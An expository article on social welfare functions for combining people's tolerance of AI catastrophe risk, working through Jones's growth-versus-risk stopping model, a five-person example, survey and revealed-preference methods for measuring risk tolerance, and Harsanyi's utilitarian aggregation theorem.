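# Social welfare functions for aggregating individual tolerance of AI risk

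## The trade-off between growth and catastrophe, and a five-person example

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks policies based on the well-being of every individual in a society. Economists and philosophers use such rules to judge taxes, health programmes and climate policy, which often help some people and harm others. Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. Faster AI development could greatly raise living standards, but many researchers believe it could also cause a catastrophe, an event that kills everyone or nearly everyone. A person's risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept in return for a stated gain. Risk tolerance varies from person to person, but a society has to choose a single pace of AI development, and the pace it should choose depends on the rule it uses to combine its members' tolerances.

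### One pace for everybody

With most risks, people can choose how much to accept. A cautious person can buy a heavier car or refuse an operation while a bolder neighbour does the opposite. But another year of AI development exposes both to the same probability of dying in a catastrophe, and neither can pay to lower only their own risk. Economists call protection from such a risk a public good, something that everybody gets if anybody does.

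The 2026 calls to slow AI development show the difficulty in practice. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July statement in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for slower capability gains and set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic could take only the first step by itself, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The other two need agreement among companies and among governments. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that includes speed limits, but rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

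A company that slows down alone loses business and leaves the risk from its rivals in place. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all held back. Each racer also has reason to ignore the harm to its rivals. In the two-player race of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a planner acting for both players counts the loss from ruin twice, because both bear it, and so requires a larger prize before deploying the technology than a single player would.

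Coordination would solve the racing problem but wouldn't settle what pace to coordinate on. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that the race is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself wrote in his September essay that society must have a say, but whoever sets the pace will set it for people who would have chosen a different one.

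### Utility, expected utility and the Pareto principle

Utility is a number that measures how good a situation is for a person. Economists evaluate risky choices by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a person's utility is 10 today and would be 12 after some gain from AI, and that death in a catastrophe has a utility of zero. If the gain comes with a 10% chance of catastrophe, expected utility is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is better than 10, so the person accepts the risk. At a 20% chance, expected utility is 9.6, and the person refuses. The two options are equally good at a one-in-six chance, which is the person's risk tolerance for this gain.

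A social welfare function starts from such numbers, one for each person. The simplest is the utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's expected utility and chooses the policy with the highest sum. Other rules give more weight to people who are worse off. Majority voting needs much less information, since it uses only each person's ranking of the policies.

A common test for any of these rules is the Pareto principle, that society should prefer one policy to another if everyone does. Few people would dispute this, at least when everyone agrees on the facts, but the principle is weak because it doesn't apply if even one person prefers the other policy.

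### Jones's model of when to stop

The economist Charles Jones reduced the trade-off to a few lines of algebra. In the model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a society lets advanced AI run for T years and then halts it. While AI runs, consumption per person grows at the rate g. It also brings a hazard rate δ, the probability of catastrophe per year while development continues. The chance of surviving until the stopping date T is therefore exp(−δT), and the survivors consume

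c = c₀ · exp(gT)

for ever after, where c₀ is consumption today. Jones simplifies further by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the only decision is how large T should be. With u(c) for the yearly utility of consuming c, and zero for death, the best T is the one that maximises

exp(−δT) · u(c₀ · exp(gT)).

Population size and the rate at which people discount the future multiply this expression by a constant, so they change the total but not the best T.

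Consider a little more development, at the margin. Per year, it costs δ · u(c), the probability of catastrophe times everything that a catastrophe would destroy. It brings g · c · u′(c): consumption rises by g · c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. The best stopping date is the one at which cost and benefit are equal:

δ · u(c) = g · c · u′(c).

Dividing both sides by δ · c · u′(c) gives Jones's condition,

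v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c)).

The value-of-life ratio, v, is the utility of being alive divided by the utility gained per unit of proportional growth in consumption. It is also the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, based on a year of life worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption of about $40,000. In the cases Jones considers, v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Society should keep AI running while v is below g/δ and halt it when v reaches that level.

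Jones then tries g = 10% and δ = 1%, so that g/δ is 10. This growth rate is about five times the American average of the past 150 years. Jones describes the hazard rates in the paper as "completely made up". With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. v therefore rises from 6 to 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The probability of surviving those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, so this society accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

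The answer is very different if extra consumption loses its value faster. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. If the coefficient is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, the utility function that fits v = 6 is 7 − 1/c. Utility today is then 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. The ratio v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%, so AI runs for about 4.5 years at a total risk of about 4%. With a coefficient of 3, it runs for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2%.

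The hazard rate matters just as much. At δ = 2%, the ratio g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so Jones's society should not start at all with any of these utility functions. Since nobody knows whether 1% or 2% is closer to the truth, the 40-year result is better read as an illustration of how the model's parts fit together than as advice.

Jones also considers a one-time risk, taken when AI is adopted, in exchange for annual growth of 10% instead of 2%. The highest acceptable risk is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility and 4.9% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the 4.9% rises to 29%, because additional years of life are measured in the same units as the years a catastrophe would take away and do not lose value the way additional consumption does.

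### What the simple model leaves out

Impatience doesn't affect the acceptable risk in Jones's first model, but only because growth and risk arrive together. When they unfold over time, impatience can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the one-off version, suppose relative risk aversion is 2 and AI immediately brings unlimited consumption. Putting more weight on the future then lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

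In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases nearly the whole case for launching superintelligence on length of life. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then lengthens the average life if the risk of universal death is below 97%, since 0.03 × 1,400 is roughly 40. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also lets the risk fall while people wait for safety research. The best delay is then usually a few years at most, though it is longer if the starting risk is very high and research is slow, or if people discount the future at 3% a year. Any comparison with Jones's figure should note that the 97% limit treats the thousandth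 extra year as worth as much as the first and counts only people already alive, leaving out the loss of all later generations.

A constant δ is another simplification. Amodei rejects it in his November essay, comparing it to rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster" and arguing that the risk depends on how companies build AI. Jones's paper likewise lists safety investment among its omissions. His follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), allows spending to lower the risk and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) added the option of pausing to Jones's model. Houlden later found an error in the code, and the corrected version shows that some pause is best for certain parameter values.

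In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models what such a delay might achieve. A company divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and safety research lowers the hazard of every later system. In Gan's scenario, full-speed development lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows the full-speed path, it has more computing power by then, so the path takes a smaller share and the rest can go on improving safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

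Gan took the 75% from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which has published proposals for pacing AI. The 8% holds only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Even so, the scenario shows how widely the inputs to this literature vary. A 75% risk over 18 months is an average hazard of about 0.92 a year, some ninety times Jones's 1%, and growth of 10% a year would fall far short of justifying it.

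Jones also assumes that society knows δ from the beginning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a technology whose danger is uncertain and which people learn about both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up is irreversible, so going slowly has an option value. If bad news arrives, less of the technology is already in place. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, revised as evidence comes in, gives the best guaranteed outcome when a regulator cannot tell what the developer knows. In this setting, the stopping date would depend on what people learn along the way instead of being fixed in advance.

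In Jones's first model, halting development ends the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that a halt is not safe if a risky technology already exists. In their January 2025 slides, they distinguish state risk, which comes from having a technology and continues after a halt, from transition risk, which comes from developing new technology and ends when development stops. Jones includes only transition risk. With a constant state risk, however small, permanent stagnation eventually ends in catastrophe; at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%. Faster development can then reduce total risk by bringing protective technology forward and by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. To the extent that AI risk is state risk, an early halt provides less safety than Jones's formula implies.

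How quickly extra consumption loses its value still matters in all of this work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a range of scenarios in which AI takes over key decisions. With what Growiec and Prettner consider realistic risk aversion, a planner would give up a great deal to avoid even a small risk of extinction and might prefer not to develop the technology. That result reverses only if utility can grow without limit, as log utility can.

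### Five people with different stopping dates

Jones models one planner with one value of v, but remarks that different people would feel very differently about the gamble. Under the paper's utility functions, poor people have a lower v than rich people and would risk more for higher living standards. An example with five invented people shows how such differences create a problem of collective choice. Ana, Ben, Carla, David and Elif all have log utility, and for now they all consume the same amount. They all face a growth rate of 10% and a hazard rate of 1%, and they agree on both figures. They differ only in v, which is 3 for Ana, 5 for Ben, 6 for Carla, 8 for David and 13 for Elif. The example takes these values as given and leaves aside how a researcher could measure v in real people.

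With log utility, v after T years of development is today's v plus gT. Setting that equal to g/δ gives each person's ideal stopping date:

T = 1/δ − v/g = 100 − 10v.

Carla has the same v that Jones uses, so the formula gives her 40 years, as in Jones's log-utility case. For Elif it gives minus 30, so her ideal date is zero, meaning she would not start.

Their risk tolerances follow from a simpler offer, a one-off doubling of consumption with a probability p of catastrophe. Doubling adds ln 2, about 0.693, to utility. A person is indifferent when (1 − p)(v + 0.693) = v, so the highest acceptable probability is

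p = 0.693 / (v + 0.693).

| Person | v | Ideal stopping date | Growth in consumption by then | Risk of catastrophe by then | Tolerance for a one-off doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 70 years | 1,097-fold | 50% | 18.8% |
| Ben | 5 | 50 years | 148-fold | 39% | 12.2% |
| Carla | 6 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | 10.4% |
| David | 8 | 20 years | 7.4-fold | 18% | 8.0% |
| Elif | 13 | 0 years | none | 0% | 5.1% |

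Elif would accept a 5.1% risk for a doubling of consumption, but she wants no AI development because the actual risk would be higher. At 10% growth a year, consumption takes 6.9 years to double, and a hazard of 1% a year over that time gives a total risk of 6.7%, which David would accept. The tolerances in the last column differ by a factor of less than four, but the ideal dates range from an immediate halt to seventy years, so fairly modest differences in attitude can produce very large disagreements about policy.

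The Pareto principle rules out only stopping later than 70 years, because all five people prefer stopping at 70 to stopping at any later date. Any move between 0 and 70 makes either Ana or Elif worse off. If society stops at Carla's 40 years, Elif's expected utility falls from 13 to 11.4, which is as bad for her as a 12% chance of catastrophe with nothing in return. If society never starts, Ana's utility is 3, compared with an expected utility of almost 5 under her preferred policy.

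## Measuring how much risk each person would accept

The five values of v in the example are invented. To estimate real ones, economists can offer people hypothetical gambles, ask what they would pay for safety, have them choose between policies, or look at the risks they already take for money. These methods come from research on more ordinary choices and dangers, and all of them have known errors. Even small errors in v matter because the ideal stopping date is so sensitive to it.

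### The standard gamble

Health economists use the standard gamble to measure how bad an illness is. They ask a person to choose between living with the illness and taking a treatment that will either cure or kill them, and they vary the chance of death until the person finds the two options equally good. If that chance is 10%, life with the illness has a utility of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

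For AI, life at today's consumption replaces the illness and a richer life replaces the cure. An interviewer might ask, "If AI would permanently double what you can consume, what is the highest chance of it killing everyone that you would accept?" Most people find it easier to say yes or no to a given number than to name one, so the interviewer can offer 50%, then 1%, then 20%, to narrow down the point where the answer changes.

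The formula that gave the five people's risk tolerances also works in reverse. With log utility, someone who accepts at most a probability p for a multiplication of consumption by m has

v = ln(m) · (1 − p)/p.

The table below converts some possible answers for a doubling of consumption. The stopping dates again assume 10% growth and a 1% hazard rate.

| Highest acceptable risk for a doubling | v | Ideal stopping date |
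|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 72 years |
| 15% | 3.9 | 61 years |
| 10% | 6.2 | 38 years |
| 8% | 8.0 | 20 years |
| 5% | 13.2 | 0 years |
| 1% | 68.6 | 0 years |
| 0.1% | 692 | 0 years |

Anyone who answers below about 6.5% has a v above 10 and wants no AI development. Rounding alone can therefore cause large errors. For example, a person whose true limit is 7.5% has an ideal date of about 15 years, but if they round to the nearest 5%, the researcher will record either 0 or 38 years.

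Many people are also reluctant to give up a certainty, and they treat a small chance of death as if it were larger. Suppose Carla, whose v is 6, treats every small probability as if it were twice as large. She will stop accepting the risk at 5.2% instead of 10.4%, and the formula will give her a v of 12.7. The researcher will conclude that she wants no AI development, when she wants 40 years of it. Health economists sometimes deal with this by making both options risky, which removes the appeal of certainty. That would suit AI well, since life without advanced AI also carries risk.

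The formula also assumes log utility, which a second gamble can test. Under log utility, someone with a v of 6 would accept a risk of up to 10.4% for a doubling of consumption and 27.7% for a tenfold increase. If relative risk aversion is 2, as in one of Jones's cases, the limits are 7.7% and 13%. Someone who answers 7.7% for the doubling could therefore have log utility and a v of 8.3, or a v of 6 and relative risk aversion of 2, which makes extra money less valuable to them. We need their answer for the tenfold increase to know which.

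### Stated willingness to pay

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for a stated benefit. A survey could ask what share of their consumption people would give up, for the rest of their lives, to remove a given risk of catastrophe. If a person would give up at most a share w to remove a probability p, then with log utility

v = −ln(1 − w)/p.

Carla would give up 5.8% of her consumption to remove a 1% risk, and 45% to remove a 10% risk. Someone who would give up only 1% to remove a 1% risk has a v of about 1. If that person were consistent, they would also accept a 41% chance of catastrophe for a doubling of consumption. Very few people would probably accept that gamble, so the same respondent's answers to the two questions are likely to imply very different values of v.

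One reason is that people give too little weight to the size of the risk. When researchers ask about ordinary dangers, people usually offer more for a larger reduction in risk, but much less than proportionally more. A respondent might offer 2% of consumption to remove a 1% risk and 3% to remove a 10% risk. The formula gives a v of 2 for the smaller risk and 0.3 for the larger one. Researchers typically check for this by asking separate groups about different reductions and seeing whether the average payments differ as much as they should. They also draw the risk as coloured squares in a large grid, which helps people see how much smaller one in 10,000 is than one in 1,000.

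The question is also hypothetical, so respondents can promise a tenth of their income without having to pay it, and many promise more than they would pay. Researchers try to reduce this overstatement by reminding people of their budgets before they answer.

A person's answer also depends on whether the question is about removing a risk or accepting one. Carla would give up 45% of her consumption to remove a 10% risk, but would need a 95% increase to accept the same risk. Both answers follow from a v of 6. They differ because nobody can pay more than they have, while there is no limit on the compensation they can ask for. A researcher who treats the two amounts as interchangeable will get v wrong even if every respondent is consistent.

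### Choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature matters to them, on the assumption that people choose the option with the highest utility. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses the method to study ethical principles for AI systems and traces it to econometrics and marketing.

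Suppose policy A raises consumption by 20% with a 2% risk of catastrophe, and policy B raises it by 5% with no risk. With log utility, A is better for anyone with a v below 6.5, so Ana, Ben and Carla would choose A, and David and Elif would choose B. A few more pairs with different numbers would narrow down each person's v, and nobody would have to name a probability. For small risks and gains, v is the weight people give to risk divided by the weight they give to the logarithm of consumption. If one percentage point of risk matters as much to someone as 6% of their consumption, their v is about 6.

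Respondents in choice experiments often simplify the task by looking at only one feature, and someone who always picks the safer policy reveals only that their v is above some limit. People also tire after a limited number of choices, so researchers can often estimate the spread of preferences in a group more reliably than any individual's preference. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* describes choice experiments as more reliable than other surveys of stated preferences because they resemble real decisions, but few people have ever made a real decision between two probabilities of extinction.

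*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment of this type, run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, left oversight to either governments or companies, and was either national or international. Putting safety first raised the probability that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China.

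None of this gives a value for v, because the proposals did not state how much innovation people would lose or how much risk they would avoid. People who saw AI as riskier also preferred safety more strongly, so someone may vote for safety because they think a catastrophe is likely or because they would accept very little risk. Distinguishing these reasons requires a question that states the probability of catastrophe.

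### Wages, purchases and the value of a statistical life

Economists can avoid hypothetical questions by studying what people do. Suppose a job pays $1,000 a year more than a similar job but carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year. For every 10,000 people who take it, each year employers pay an extra $10 million and, on average, one more worker dies. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. In general, this value is the amount people are willing to pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Economists can also calculate it from purchases, for example from the extra price buyers pay for a safer car.

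US government agencies value a life at $10 million or more when they set safety policy, as Jones notes in the 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI risk. Consumption per person in the US was about $56,000 in 2023, so the remaining life of an average 40-year-old is worth around 180 years of consumption. Dividing by the roughly 40 years they have left gives a v of about 4.5. Jones's earlier figure of about 6 used the same value for a year of life but a lower figure for consumption. With log utility, lowering v from 6 to 4.5 moves the ideal stopping date from 40 years to 55.

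The value of life is also uncertain, so Jones (2025) varies it by up to half in either direction. This gives a v between 2.2 and 6.7, and an ideal stopping date between 33 and 78 years.

Wages are a poor guide to what any one person would accept. A dangerous job may also be dirty or unpleasant, so not all of the extra pay is for the risk. Workers may not know how dangerous the job is. Those who take it are also likely to be less worried about risk than those who refuse, so their pay is weak evidence of what the most cautious people would accept. At best, a worker's decision gives a limit. Someone who takes the job for an extra $1,000 needed no more than that to accept the risk, and an equally qualified person who turned it down may have needed more.

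Estimates based on small risks are also hard to extend to large ones. If a life is valued at $10 million, people should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than US GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones points out that this isn't absurd, because the payment protects the person's entire remaining life and can be spread over many years. For a 10% risk, the same multiplication gives $1 million, which most people could never pay. With log utility, multiplying overstates the payment, and the error grows with the risk. For someone with a v of 6, multiplication gives payments of 6% and 60% of lifetime consumption for risks of 1% and 10%, while the exact figures are 5.8% and 45%.

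Jones also uses the Covid-19 pandemic as evidence of what a whole society gives up for safety. The United States lost almost 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If the cutbacks removed all of that risk, they imply a value of only about $1.1 million per life at today's GDP per person, and a higher value if they removed only part of it. Jones warns against reading too much into the comparison, since nobody thinks 4% was the ideal amount to give up. Jones also cites an earlier calculation by Hall, Jones and Klenow that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

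There is much less behaviour to observe with AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, notes that uses such as emergency response and urgent medical decisions have neither an agreed failure rate nor a record of accidents from which to derive one. It calls for public deliberation to set acceptable rates, much as experts agreed on the one-in-a-billion standard in aviation. How much extinction risk people accept is even harder to infer, because no society has a record of past extinctions to learn from, so researchers have to ask people directly.

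### What people answer when asked about AI catastrophe

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports results from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

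Refusing a 1% risk does not convert directly into a value of v, because the offer was extra years of life and a better climate instead of higher consumption. But it can be compared with the risk a person would accept if they counted only expected years of life. Someone with 40 years left would accept a risk of up to 33% for 20 more years, as in Bostrom's calculation, even if they placed no value on solving climate change. A person who refuses at 1% is treating the 20 years and the climate together as worth less than five months of their present life. Impatience is unlikely to explain this, since they would have to discount the future at more than 11% a year. Noetel's article does not specify how many deaths count as a catastrophe, and if respondents imagined something less than extinction, their answers are even more cautious.

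The answers about delay fit ordinary values of v more easily. Suppose that AI doubles consumption on arrival, that any catastrophe happens at the same moment, and that a person has 40 years left and cares only about their own life. With log utility, the 10-year delay is better for anyone with a v above 3.1. Four of the five people in the example would support it and Ana would be almost indifferent, so Jones's model would predict 80% support. If AI raised consumption tenfold, only people with a v above 10 would support the delay. The answers therefore depend heavily on how large a gain respondents had in mind.

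With a 50-year delay, by contrast, a person with 40 years left would never see the benefits of AI. If the risk without a delay is again 5% and the gain is a doubling, that person would support the delay for selfish reasons only if their v were above 13.2, slightly more than Elif's. Either most Australians are about as cautious as Elif, or they were also thinking about their children and grandchildren.

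Noetel gives most prominence to a different result, that 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is one in 30 million per flight. This is a poor measure of risk tolerance. If people applied the same limit to a doubling of consumption, their v would be about 21 million. The question asked what standard AI should meet and offered nothing in return for a lower one, so respondents had no reason not to choose a strict standard.

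Many other polls ask about the pace of AI or the likelihood of disaster. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Both kinds of answer matter for collective choice, but neither measures how much risk a person would accept for a stated gain.

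### Small probabilities, refusals and disbelief

Part of the problem is how surveys record answers. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, using a slider that starts at 0% and moves in steps of 1%. If used to measure tolerance, a slider like this could not distinguish someone who would accept a 0.4% risk for a doubling of consumption, with a v of about 170, from someone who would accept none. It would also record zero for anyone who skipped the question without moving the slider. A scale whose options differ by factors of ten, such as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, would avoid the first problem.

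People also struggle to express how much worse one disaster is than another. The survey in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate what AI might do within ten years. They rated "knows my secrets" and "leads to personal loneliness" as worse than "destroys humanity". Many of them were probably rating how much each statement bothered them rather than which outcome they would prefer. A rating scale with a fixed end also leaves little room to say that one outcome is a million times worse than another. Offering people a gamble or a choice between policies forces them to compare outcomes directly.

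Some respondents will not accept any risk, whatever the benefit. The formula then gives an infinite v, and a single infinite value makes it impossible to calculate an average. Respondents may answer zero because they find the question offensive, because they think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives, or simply because they mean that the risk should be very small. Follow-up questions with much lower probabilities, such as one in a million, can identify people who would accept some risk. Researchers should not discard very cautious answers just because they look extreme. In Growiec and Prettner's calculations, a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid an extinction risk even when that risk is capped at a level that seems almost negligible, especially if growth is fast and the planner is patient.

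Disbelief can bias the answers in either direction. If Carla thinks there is only a 50% chance that she will get the promised doubling, she will accept a risk of 5.5% at most, and the formula will put her v at 12 instead of 6. If she believes in the doubling but thinks the real danger is half of what the interviewer says, she will accept 21%, and her v will appear to be 2.7. Bias in either direction is plausible. Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so many may have suspected that a stated risk of 1% was too low. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at Americans who disagreed with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among those who explained why, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

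Changing the wording may not help much. In 2023, YouGov repeated a poll on AI and human extinction after removing the assumption that AI could end humanity and dropping an earlier question that mentioned fears of profound risks. The results hardly changed: 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 10% thought it impossible that AI would end humanity. This suggests that the leading questions caused little bias, but the poll measured concern, and the same changes might have more effect on a question about accepted risk. A more direct way to deal with disbelief is to ask people afterwards how likely they thought the gain and the catastrophe really were, and to use those probabilities in the formula.

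### One's own death and everyone's

In Jones's calculations, a death in an AI catastrophe counts the same as a death from Covid-19, and the value of a statistical life comes from risks that kill people one at a time. People may not see extinction this way. It would also kill their children and friends and end whatever they hoped to leave behind, which could make them much less willing to accept the risk. Or they may find extinction so remote that they hardly react to it.

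There is some evidence for the second possibility. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that messages about extinction mobilised people least in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children mobilised them most. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate extinction to their own lives. It also mentions exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compound growth. This bias would also affect how people judge the benefits they are offered in exchange for the risk, because few people realise that 10% growth for 40 years multiplies consumption by 55. A survey should therefore state the final level of consumption as well as the growth rate.

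*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a similar pattern in a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title overstates the result, since people can care about a danger and still think that a politician can do more about prices or health care. But the result suggests that people's answers about extinction may have little connection with what else they want. If so, a v based on those answers would be a weak guide to their preferences.

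Researchers could ask each person two questions to separate the two kinds of death. One would offer a doubling of consumption with a chance that the respondent alone dies, and the other would offer the same gain with a chance that everyone dies. Suppose someone accepts a 10% risk in the personal version and 2% in the collective one. The corresponding values of v are 6.2 and 34, and the difference measures how much they care about other people's survival. That person would want 38 years of AI development if only their own life counted, and none if their concern for others counted too. Using the larger value in a social welfare function that adds up everyone's well-being would count other people's lives twice, because the sum already includes them.

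## Adding up utilities: Harsanyi's theorem and the utilitarian rule

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's expected utility. Jeremy Bentham recommended adding up people's pleasures and pains in much the same way, but neither he nor John Stuart Mill explained why adding is the right way to combine them, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. A society could also multiply utilities, or consider only the worst-off person. The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where he proved that a society that meets a few modest-looking conditions must rank policies by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

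### The aggregation theorem

The theorem is about a fixed group of people who compare lotteries. A lottery here is any list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, so every stopping date is one. Stopping after 30 years, for example, gives a 74% chance of consuming 20 times as much as today and a 26% chance of death. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the conditions as follows:

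1. Each person's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Society's preferences obey the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

Everyone must also use the same probabilities, because the conditions can contradict one another when people differ in both beliefs and utilities. If all this holds, society's utility is

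W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where each U is one person's expected utility, each a is a positive weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

The axioms require that people can compare any two lotteries and rank them consistently. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both must not change which one they prefer. Finally, no outcome may be so bad that people refuse even the smallest risk of it, however large the gain. Some survey respondents refuse every risk of catastrophe, so the theorem does not cover them.

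*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* shows that if society's preferences violate the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities.

### Why the utilities add up

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. It works for any two people, here called Ana and Elif. We set each woman's utility to 0 for her worst outcome and 1 for her best, and society's utility to 0 if both get their worst outcome and 1 if both get their best. We write W(a, e) for society's utility when Ana's utility is a and Elif's is e.

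Now toss a fair coin. In the first lottery, heads gives Ana a and Elif e, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives Ana a and Elif 0, while tails gives Ana 0 and Elif e. Ana has an even chance of a in both lotteries, and Elif has an even chance of e. Both women are indifferent, so society must be too. Since society obeys the expected-utility axioms,

½W(a, e) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, e).

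W(0, 0) is zero, so W(a, e) = W(a, 0) + W(0, e). Society's utility is already a sum of one part that depends only on Ana and another that depends only on Elif.

It remains to show that each part rises in a straight line. On this scale, a utility of a means that Ana is indifferent between her outcome and a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability a and the worst otherwise. If Elif gets 0 either way, she doesn't mind which of the two Ana has, so society is indifferent as well, and W(a, 0) = a · W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Elif, and so

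W(a, e) = a · W(1, 0) + e · W(0, 1).

The two weights, W(1, 0) and W(0, 1), measure how good it is for society if one woman gets her best outcome while the other gets her worst. The axioms require only that both weights be positive. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, one can always rescale the two utilities so that the weights disappear from the formula, but somebody still has to choose the scales.

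The coin toss in the proof requires society to be indifferent between a lottery in which the two women do well or badly together and one in which exactly one of them does well. Applied to catastrophes, the same argument implies that a 20% chance that all five people die is as bad as the certain death of one of them, picked at random. Jones makes the same assumption but acknowledges that many people would judge the two cases differently, which could make them more cautious about AI.

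*Harsanyi's trick*, a critical commentary on the theorem, argues that the conditions look harmless one at a time but together rule out many reasonable views, such as the view that an extra unit of utility matters less to society if the person who gets it is already well off. This is true, but it is hardly an error in the theorem. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to give up one of the conditions, and the objections below differ mainly in which one they reject.

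### Thirty years for five people

If all five people have the same weight, society should choose the T that maximises

exp(−δT) · Σ(vᵢ + gT).

One more year of AI development adds g to each person's utility if they survive, and it costs δ times the utility they would have had. Across five people, cost and benefit are equal when the average of vᵢ + gT equals g/δ. The best date is therefore

T = (g/δ − mean v)/g.

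The mean of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13 is 7, so the formula gives (10 − 7)/0.1 = 30 years, with a 26% risk of catastrophe. This society makes the same choice as one where everyone has a v of 7. The table compares the result with never starting and with Carla's ideal of 40 years.

| Expected utility | Never start | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.00 | 4.44 | 4.69 |
| Ben | 5.00 | 5.93 | 6.03 |
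| Carla | 6.00 | 6.67 | 6.70 |
| David | 8.00 | 8.15 | 8.04 |
| Elif | 13.00 | 11.85 | 11.40 |
| Total | 35.00 | 37.04 | 36.87 |

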